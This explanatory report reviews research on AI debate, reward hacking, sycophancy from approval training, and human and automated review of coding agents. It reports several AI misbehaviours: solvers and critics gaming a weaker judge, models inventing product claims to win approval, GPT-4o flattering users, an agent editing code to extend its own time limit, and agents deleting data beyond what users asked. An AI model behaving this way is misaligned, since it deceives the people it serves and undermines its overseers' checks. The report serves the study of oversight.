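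Irving and colleagues prove a general version of this. A judge who can only make quick checks can, without help, confirm an answer that comes with a short proof. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem that a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if it would take an enormously long time. They call this an analogy, since real debaters aren't perfect and people are not algorithms. The claim that a migration is safe also may not divide neatly into parts the way a count of prime numbers does.

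No secret agreement could raise both agents' scores, so the rules remove one motive for collusion. However, the score determines only what training rewards. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) separately asks whether a trained system pursues the objective it was trained on. His version of debate therefore adds tools for inspecting the system's internal workings.

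### When debate helps the judge

The first experiment used images of handwritten digits. Two programs argued about which digit an image showed by revealing single pixels to a judge that couldn't see the rest. When the judge saw six pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

Debates in words were less successful at first. Early debates of one or two turns about long reading passages did not significantly improve judges' accuracy, according to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). That study let the debaters quote from the passage, which the judge couldn't read, and let the judge ask questions between turns. This helped when skilled people debated, but not when GPT-4 did.

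In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues got better results with language models as debaters, again arguing about a text hidden from the judge. The same year, a team led by Zachary Kenton at Google DeepMind extended the tests to subjects such as mathematics, programming and logic. Debate did better than *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that may be wrong. But when the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate did not reliably do better than having the judge answer alone.

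Much of the early benefit may simply have come from seeing more evidence. Khan's unaided judges had to answer questions about a story they hadn't read, while those who watched a debate saw the most useful quotations from it. That advantage is real, and the developer is in a similar position to the unaided judges when the agent has read all the shop's code and the developer hasn't. But it doesn't show that debate makes people better at judging evidence they already have.

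Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this with 507 people and no hidden text. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated statements about ten little-known scientific and technical subjects, taking three turns each. The judges, who were not experts, chose between the two statements before and after reading the debate. The table compares their results with those of Khan's team.

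| Judges | Without debate | With debate |
|---|---|---|
| People, story hidden (Khan's team) | 60% | 88% |
| Language models, story hidden (Khan's team) | 48% | 76% |
| People, little-known subjects (Carro and colleagues) | 41% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2, the same subjects | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, the same subjects | 85% | 79% |

The human judges' gain in the newer trial is smaller than it looks. They started at 41% accuracy, so a debate that merely confused them into guessing would have raised it to 50%. Consultancy left people about where they began, at 51% before and 49% after, but that group started near 50%, so guessing would not have raised its accuracy. In a further test, the judges read a debate on one question and then answered a related one, and their accuracy rose from 51% to 58%, which could easily be chance.

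When Carro and colleagues combined several people's verdicts by weighted voting, accuracy rose from 46% to 65%, the best result for human judges. None of the methods they tried for combining language models' verdicts significantly improved the models' accuracy, which weakens the case for replacing the human judge with a panel of cheap models.

Better debaters may also win through better rhetoric. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) examines whether deliberate rhetorical strategies give one side an advantage with human judges. It also points out that exposing a flaw is useful only if the judge recognises it as a flaw.

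In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when a critic helps. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a second copy of that model acted as the critic by agreeing or disagreeing with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. The judge could see the whole problem. In three of five pairings of models, adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. In the other two pairings, it made no difference.

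The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's objections. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the judge checked less after a critic joined, and treated the objections as one more opinion to summarise. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense. A critic who knows no more than the developer can add little, and a developer who doesn't look up the billing program's schedule can't tell a good objection from an invented one.

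Where the critic did help, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. That is the more valuable kind of improvement for the shop. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a developer could get most of the benefit from a single critical review.

### Training through debate

Those trials tested debate as an aid to judging. Irving and colleagues wanted to use it for training, where the agents have many thousands of attempts to discover what wins. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tried this on difficult mathematics problems. One model was trained both to write solutions and to criticise them, and a weaker model, kept fixed, was the judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and if six votes favoured it, the solver earned a reward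 of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

Kenton and colleagues also trained a model without a critic. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it had learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% without the critic and 74.7% with it. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap.

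Debate's stability matters more than the two-point difference, because a company that can't measure true value doesn't know when to stop training. Debate allowed more training before the solver began exploiting the judge. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge further, the exploitation began sooner, but letting the solver answer the criticism offset this.

The critic could exploit the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, its criticisms grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. A limit of 150 words or fewer prevented this but left the critic less room to explain complicated errors. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably lead the players to exploit the judge unless designers restrict them. They also describe a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the solver became more accurate but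 the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

### Competing to please an audience

Businesses, politicians and people on social media already compete for approval, and they usually don't win it by correcting a rival's mistakes. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) simulated this kind of competition. The title refers to competitive success that comes with harmful behaviour.

El and Zou used two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. A model wrote two versions of each text, and an audience of 20 simulated people chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version that most of the audience preferred. In a second method, they also trained it to predict what the audience thought of each version.

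The next table gives the second method's results. The first column of figures shows how often the audience preferred the trained model to the original, so 50% would mean no improvement. The other columns show the percentage of messages in which another language model found a problem, before and after training. False content means misrepresentation of the product in sales and disinformation elsewhere. The last column covers populist rhetoric in elections and encouragement of harmful behaviour on social media.

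| Task and model | Audience preferred trained model | False content | Populist or harmful content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% to 1.3% | not measured |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% to 2.6% | not measured |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% to 7.2% | 26.7% to 29.9% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% to 6.4% | 23.0% to 25.0% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% to 4.8% | 1.6% to 1.9% |
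| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% to 5.5% | 1.0% to 1.4% |

Problems became more common in nine of the ten comparisons, even though El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. The exception was Llama's social media posts, which became more accurate as they became more popular.

El and Zou's summary makes the effect sound larger. It reports 188.6% more disinformation on social media, a rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts, or about three more false posts in every hundred. For sales and elections, it pairs the audience gain from one training run with the rise in harmful content from another. For example, the 6.3-point gain in sales and the 14% rise in misrepresentation both come from Llama, but from different training methods.

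Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches, choosing them in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. The cause is less certain, because El and Zou compared trained models with untrained ones, and some of the increase might have come from further training of any kind. A model trained on versions picked at random would have helped to separate the effect of selecting for approval from the effect of training itself.

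In one example, the trained model said a watch case was made of soft, flexible silicone, though the product description didn't mention silicone. The simulated customers saw only the pitches, so they couldn't tell that this detail was made up. The competing pitch came from the same model, which would have gained nothing by pointing this out.

### What the contest rewards

An agent that competes only for approval can do better by lying. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent proposes the overnight copy. The developer approves half the time if the agent admits that nobody can undo the copy, and 60% of the time if it falsely claims that the shop can undo it. A critic can change this, but only if the judge believes good objections more often than bad ones.

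Suppose a rival now objects to every plan, and the agent loses whenever the developer believes the objection. If the developer never believes objections to honest plans, honesty becomes the better strategy once the developer believes more than 17% of the objections to dishonest ones. But if the developer believes 30% of the invented objections to honest plans, an honest agent wins only 35% of the time, and honesty is the better strategy only if the developer believes more than 42% of the objections to dishonest plans. If the developer believes both kinds of objection equally often, the false claim keeps its full relative advantage.

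AI systems competing for approval can be rewarded for exposing errors that the judge can confirm, or for saying whatever the judge likes. Kenton and colleagues' experiment contained both kinds of competition. Their critic was assigned to expose errors, but without a word limit it won by writing at length. Which kind of competition a critic is in depends on whether the judge can check what it says, not on its assigned role.

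### A tournament of scientific hypotheses

Google's Co-Scientist, a research system built on the company's Gemini language models, uses competition to decide which ideas scientists see first. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, describe a process with these main steps:

1. A scientist writes a research goal and any constraints.
2. Some agents propose hypotheses after searching the literature and simulating debates among experts.
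3. Others review the hypotheses for correctness, novelty and safety, and discard those with obvious flaws.
4. A ranking agent compares hypotheses in pairs. It simulates a debate of several turns for the leading ones and makes a quicker comparison for the rest.
5. Another agent combines, simplifies or refines the winners, and the new versions enter the tournament alongside the old ones.
6. The scientist receives a ranked list and an overview, and chooses what to test.

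The ranking uses Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. Every hypothesis starts at 1,200 and gains or loses points with each contest. In the standard formula, the chance that hypothesis A beats hypothesis B is

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_A-R_B)/400}},$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are their ratings. A lead of 100 points gives a 64% chance of winning. This is the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale, so here too a hypothesis can outrank all its rivals and still be wrong.

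The tournament contains both kinds of contest. The reviewers look for errors, and some of them can search the literature. When Gottweis and colleagues gave them ideas that scientists had already published, reviewers without search rated the ideas' novelty at 6.1 out of 10, and those with search rated it at 2.4. But another agent summarises what tends to win and lose, and the system adds the summary to the other agents' instructions, so later hypotheses can become better science or just become more likely to win.

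Average ratings rose throughout the process across 203 research goals. The rise could reflect real improvement or only greater success at winning approval, since the approval models' scores in Gao and colleagues' experiments kept rising after true value had begun to fall. Gottweis and colleagues checked the ratings against known answers using GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Answers with higher ratings were right more often, and the top-rated answer was right 78.4% of the time. The ratings are therefore informative about correctness, at least for questions with a definite answer.

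Open research questions were harder. Gottweis and colleagues used a test built from recent biology papers to measure how well the reviewers' scores separated correct ideas from incorrect ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The result was 0.52, or 0.60 when the reviewers had guidance drawn from earlier reviews. The test measured only the reviews, but the tournament needs the same kind of judgement.

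Experts also compared Co-Scientist's output with that of three other AI systems on 11 research goals, without knowing which system had produced each output. They ranked Co-Scientist best overall, with an average rank of 2.36 on a scale from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). Random ranking would give each system an average of 2.5, so the preference was slight. The experts' rankings broadly agreed with the Elo ratings, but Gottweis and colleagues say larger studies are needed to draw reliable conclusions.

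#### Results from the laboratory

The best-known tests concern acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Co-Scientist looked for existing drugs that might treat it, and cancer specialists received the 30 top-ranked candidates. They chose five to test in the laboratory, and three of these inhibited cancer cells. One of the three, binimetinib, had shown limited benefit in an earlier trial with leukaemia patients, though Co-Scientist suggested using it at a different stage of treatment.

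The researchers then asked for drugs with no earlier evidence against this cancer. Experts picked three from the top of the list, and one, KIRA6, worked. In the most sensitive line of cancer cells, it took effect at an eighteenth of the dose needed to affect the non-cancerous comparison cells. In two other lines, though, it took a higher dose to affect the cancer cells than the comparison cells. The researchers also tested seven drug combinations that the system proposed. The drugs reinforced each other in five of the combinations in one line of cancer cells, and in three in another.

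In work on liver disease, experts selected three top-ranked biological targets, and drugs aimed at two of them reduced scarring in miniature lab-grown livers. In a study of antibiotic resistance, the system's top-ranked hypothesis matched a discovery that a research group had made but not yet published.

These are useful results for a few hours of an expert's time. In the search for drug combinations, writing the goal took less than an hour and the final review took about three hours. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) argues that such evidence supports the limited claim that, with experts guiding the work, the system produced candidates that did well in laboratory dishes. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, similarly describes the loop from AI hypothesis to experiment and back as still often anecdotal.

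The laboratory results are even weaker evidence about the tournament. Every drug tested alone came from near the top of the list, and experts had then made their own selection. The ranking may have identified the good candidates, but the experts might have found as many in a random sample of the system's ideas. A laboratory could find out by testing some low-ranked hypotheses alongside the top-ranked ones, without telling the scientists which were which.

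## What deployed systems show about approval

In a trial, researchers can know the right answer, but participants usually spend only a few hours working on somebody else's task. Companies have records of many more decisions, made by people whose own work was at stake, but nobody has checked how many of those decisions were right.

According to figures that Anthropic published in August 2026, Claude Code users approved 97% of the agent's permission requests but rejected 39% of its plans, so they rejected plans 13 times as often.

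### Why people reject more plans than commands

Users see far more commands than plans. Anthropic says developers make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day in response to its permission requests, often in the middle of a project. A plan usually arrives before the work starts, when the user is already thinking about what they want and changes are easy. Plans are also easier to understand. The online shop's developer can see that the overnight copy means closing for six hours, but a command to delete a folder looks much the same whether the folder holds temporary files or the only backup. More also depends on a plan, because a bad one can spoil all the work that follows.

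Rejecting a plan is also milder, because in plan mode the user does it by choosing to keep planning. A developer who likes double writing but wants it to run for three weeks instead of two would presumably count as rejecting the plan. Anthropic's figures don't show how much each of these factors contributes. The company could find out by changing one thing at a time, such as by adding a plain-language explanation to some users' permission requests.

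A high rejection rate doesn't prove good judgement either. Suppose 30% of plans contain a serious flaw. A developer who rejects 90% of the flawed plans and 17% of the sound ones will reject 39% overall. A developer who dislikes long plans and rejects 39% of both kinds will have the same overall rate. About 5% of the plans the first developer approves will be flawed, compared with 30% for the second.

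The 97% approval rate is just as hard to interpret. If one request in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer who refused only those would approve 99.9%. Anthropic accepts that most requests are probably safe and routine, but thinks such a high rate suggests that many users click without reading. The trial with 1,053 testers is much better evidence for that, because the people running it knew which command was dangerous and the testers did not. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave an approval rate of 93%, so refusals have fallen from 7% to 3%. Better commands, less careful users or a different mix of customers could each explain the fall.

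These rates also leave out commands that didn't need approval. As of June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked at what the agent went on to do, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. It included only accounts whose owners had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded each session on how much harm the agent had done and how explicitly the user had asked for it. On the ten-point scale for harm, overwriting a scratch file scored 0 and deleting rows from a live database scored 7.

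Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm of severity 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode, where software reviews the agent's actions. Auto mode also had a lower rate at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

The comparison has serious limits. Nobody assigned sessions to the two methods at random, and people working on important live systems may prefer manual approval, which Anthropic recommends for high-stakes changes. Their sessions would contain more serious harm even if both methods worked equally well. Some of the harm under manual approval may also have come from commands that ran without review because the user's own rules allowed them. Auto mode ignores the broadest of those rules.

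The percentages also depend on how often the safety system flags each kind of session. If it flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 in auto mode, the percentages above would mean about 6 harmful sessions under manual approval and 7 in auto mode. The real flag rates could just as easily favour auto mode by more than the published percentages do. The model that graded the sessions may also miss the same kinds of harm as the model that reviews actions in auto mode, which would make auto mode look safer than it is.

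According to the earlier article, the software blocked only 0.4% of the harmless actions in a test on 10,000 ordinary actions by the agent at Anthropic, so it doesn't achieve its results by blocking nearly everything. But it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the software detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the code's shared history. Anthropic says that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action by hand.

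These figures suggest that software does at least as well as most people do when they approve manually. They are much weaker evidence of how it compares with an attentive person who knows the system.

### A chatbot trained on thumbs-up

User feedback can also shape the next version of a system, as it did when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

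OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account of what went wrong. The company trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

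Users' ratings can be a useful signal and still lead training to favour flattery if they are given too much weight. In an invented example, an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings make up 20% of the total, the honest answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68, even though neither signal has become less accurate.

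OpenAI's checks before the release didn't stop the update. The update did well on standard tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, so OpenAI had to weigh their impressions against the good results. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

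The trial with users was a poor check for flattery because it measured thumbs-up ratings and preferences between answers, the same kind of judgement that had helped to train the model. If users reward flattery, both the training and the trial will favour it. The expert testers and the monitoring after release provided more independent evidence. Within two days of the full release, usage data, internal signals and feedback from many more users had made the problem clear.

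It is less certain that the thumbs-up ratings caused the problem. OpenAI had also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and how it incorporated newer data. It called its explanation an early assessment and didn't report an experiment that removed only the ratings. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That might reduce advice that people come to regret, but it would do less to reduce flattery they never recognize.

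### How people rate conversations that mislead them

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied this problem in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. They used software to look for conversations that could leave a person with false beliefs, lead them to adopt the chatbot's moral judgements instead of forming their own, or get them to act against their own values. They call this risk *disempowerment potential*. Even the most common kind of severe case, which involved false beliefs, occurred in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations.

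They then examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The table compares the share of positive ratings with the average for all rated interactions, first for conversations with only a moderate or severe risk of harm, then for those with signs that the harm had actually happened.

| What the conversation affected | Ratings where there was a risk | Ratings where there were signs of harm |
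|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Above average | Above average |
| Moral judgements | Above average | Well below average |
| Actions | Above average | Well below average |

The difference between beliefs and actions makes sense, because users can't give a bad rating for a mistake they haven't discovered. Some people sent a partner or relative a message that the chatbot had written, then came back and said things like "I regretted it instantly". Ratings can reflect that regret if the company collects them late enough. People who had come to believe in a conspiracy with the chatbot's encouragement mostly went on believing it, so they had no reason to give a bad rating.

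Part of this pattern comes from the method, because the software could detect harmful actions only if the user mentioned them in the same conversation, and people often mention such actions because they regret them. Someone who sent a bad message and never told Claude about it wouldn't appear in the last column. The low ratings therefore don't show that users reliably give bad advice low ratings.

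Sharma and colleagues also can't tell how the same people would have rated a better answer. The ratings apply to whole conversations, and people who leave ratings may differ from those who don't. The researchers found the same pattern across all subjects, which counts against the explanation that the risky conversations concerned subjects where ratings are generally high.

A separate experiment suggests that approval models can learn the same preference. The researchers had a Claude model write 3,600 prompts designed to get harmful responses of this kind from a chatbot, then kept the 360 that seemed most likely to succeed. An approval model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes preferred the harmful ones. The prompts don't represent ordinary use, so the result doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

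### Twice as much code and less human review

Software companies have better information than chatbot makers about what happens after approval, because they record every change to their code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief had told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI. Developers submit each change as a *pull request*, which colleagues can review before the change becomes part of the company's code. By April 2026, the average developer was submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. The researchers attribute at least a 1.5-fold increase to AI, and can't tell how much of the rest it caused.

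Pull requests that undid an earlier change made up a slightly smaller share of the total than before. If reviewers had been letting many more bad changes through, developers should have had to undo more of them. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were also no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is some of the best evidence that approval can still work in practice when AI greatly increases the amount of work to review.

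However, people did less of the reviewing. Pull requests more than tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Among the changes people reviewed, the share with a written comment fell from about 44% to 31%. A typical reviewer still left comments in about three reviews a month, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. A good change may need no comment, but this pattern looks more like people running out of time than like an improvement in the code. The process that held up therefore mixed human and automated review, and the study can't show which of them was responsible.

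Undone changes are also a narrow measure of quality. Developers undo a change only after someone notices a problem, and they often fix the problem with a new change instead. If the online shop's migration loses one order in a thousand, nobody may notice for months, and by then the shop may depend too heavily on the new database to go back. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, service failures and code that is hard to maintain. They had little time to observe such problems, because the share of AI-written changes rose fastest after November 2025 and the data end in April 2026. A constant share of undone changes can also hide a growing number of them, since developers undo three times as many if the total number of changes triples.

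Open-source projects have a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines AI-related code from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes that did show signs of it. The gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for most of it. Among "fleet operators", which seems to mean people running many agents at once, the rate fell below 30%. This group reviewed only about 50% of changes in early 2024, before agents were in use, so AI didn't create their habit of skipping review.

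### Approval fatigue and the irony of automation

People who approve one request after another tend to stop paying close attention, a problem known as *approval fatigue*. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) connects it with what Lisanne Bainbridge called an *irony of automation* in 1983. As a machine takes over more of a job, its operator gets less practice and knows less about what is going on. But the operator still has to step in when the machine fails, which tends to happen in the most unusual and difficult cases.

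A developer who has migrated ten databases by hand has probably learned to look for programs that write to them at odd hours, but one who has approved ten of an agent's migrations may never have had to. The approver may do well until the agent overlooks such a program, such as one that handles billing, and the team most needs someone with the experience to catch it.

More reliable AI can make this problem worse. Knowledge at Wharton summarises research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on the cost of keeping reviewers alert. If a proper check takes three minutes, a reviewer finds a fault about once an hour when one action in 20 is faulty, but only about once every 50 hours when one in 1,000 is. An employer will struggle to reward people for staying attentive that long. Bastani and Cachon conclude that a company might rationally prefer a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged,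 or stop paying for oversight and accept occasional failures. They see more promise in AI that is predictably good at some tasks and bad at others, because people then know which tasks to check.

Mitchell and colleagues describe a feedback loop that starts when a tired reviewer approves a plan because its explanation sounds fluent. The company treats the approval as a sign of success and trains the agent on it. The agent learns to write confident summaries and simple plans that are easy to skim, so reviewers are less likely to check them carefully. The company then trains on these later approvals, which are even less informative.

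There is evidence for parts of this loop. The testers in Anthropic's trial caught fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on, and Cursor trains its agent on users' reactions. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, a chatbot learned to exploit simulated users who rewarded harmful answers. But nobody has measured the whole loop in a deployed product. That would require showing that reviewers' fatigue changed the training data, that the agent's style changed as a result, and that the new style made reviewers less careful. Mitchell and colleagues present the loop as a possibility and suggest tracking whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its users show more signs of fatigue.

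Companies can also interrupt the loop by training on something other than approval, such as whether code passes its tests. A falling rate of disagreement may just mean that the agent has improved. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan already under way. This difference is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt.

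### Asking less often and showing more

The most direct remedy for fatigue is to ask people less often. In auto mode, Claude Code reads files and edits those in the current project without a check, since developers can review and undo the edits later. The software reviews riskier actions, such as running commands or contacting outside services, and returns control to the user after it blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. There is reasonable evidence that this stops more dangerous commands than asking people who approve requests out of habit, but there isn't yet good evidence that people who receive fewer requests read the remaining ones more carefully. The high rejection rate for plans is encouraging, but plans differ from commands in too many other ways to settle that question.

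Companies can reserve human approval for actions that are hard or impossible to reverse. The shop's developer might let the agent copy records freely, because a bad copy does no harm while the old database is still running, but require approval before the agent switches the old database off. Someone still has to identify the irreversible steps in advance, which is hard if nobody remembers the billing program.

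Such a gate is still needed after the plan is approved. Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory to describe how an agent's actions can drift from the user's goal and from its own plan. In one of their examples, a research agent from the company Sakana AI was supposed to keep its experiments within a time limit. When some took too long, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit. No reviewer could have found that in the original plan. Passi and Singh argue that people can intervene effectively only if they understand what the system can do, can see what it is doing and have real control over it.

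A reviewer also needs information that the agent didn't write. Anthropic's software reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. The reviewer also doesn't see the results of those actions, such as the contents of a web page, because they might contain hidden instructions from an attacker. When the explanations and results were included, the reviewer did worse on Anthropic's test of cases where the agent had overstepped. This is useful direct evidence, but it comes from a small test of software and might not apply to people. For human reviewers, Mitchell and colleagues suggest comparing the agent's summaries with the raw record of its actions. They also recommend against using a reviewer who benefits from approval, such as a developer with a deadline.

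Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors in the agent's work to see whether reviewers catch them, as Anthropic's trial did with its dangerous commands. Planted errors have a known right answer, which approval and rejection rates lack, and a company could use the results to decide when a reviewer needs a break. But Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this involves monitoring employees closely, and that reviewers who know their score matters may become good at finding planted errors rather than real ones.

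Most of their other remedies, such as rotating staff or having them regularly work without AI, come from research on earlier kinds of automation and on how people use computers. Their paper doesn't test these remedies on people who oversee agents. Early evidence suggests that people like systems less when the design discourages overreliance, so a company that chooses its review screens by customer satisfaction might drop the ones that reduce overreliance.

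After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials look good. This makes users' approval one piece of evidence among several in the company's release decisions. It will work only if managers are willing to delay a product that customers seem to like because a few testers have doubts.

### What European law requires

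The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classifies as high-risk, including many used in hiring and credit decisions. An agent that moves a small shop's order records would not normally be classified as high-risk.

Article 14, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, requires the company that supplies a high-risk system to enable effective oversight. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, monitor its operation, detect unexpected behaviour, and remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The article also covers interpreting the output, disregarding or overriding it, and stopping the system. An "approve" button would not satisfy these requirements if the person pressing it had no way to judge what they were approving.

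The duty to keep people aware of automation bias may be difficult to enforce, as Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) explain in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. A supplier can warn reviewers about the bias, but they may still give in to it after making dozens of decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier also argue that the Act's focus on suppliers does too little about causes in a system's design and in the setting where people use it. The supplier of a hiring system, for example, doesn't decide how many applications each reviewer must review per hour.

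These rules do not take effect until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, a timeline updated in October 2026. The EU postponed both dates in 2026, partly because the technical standards that would help companies comply were late. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published one, on quality management for companies that supply AI systems, and were still working on the others.
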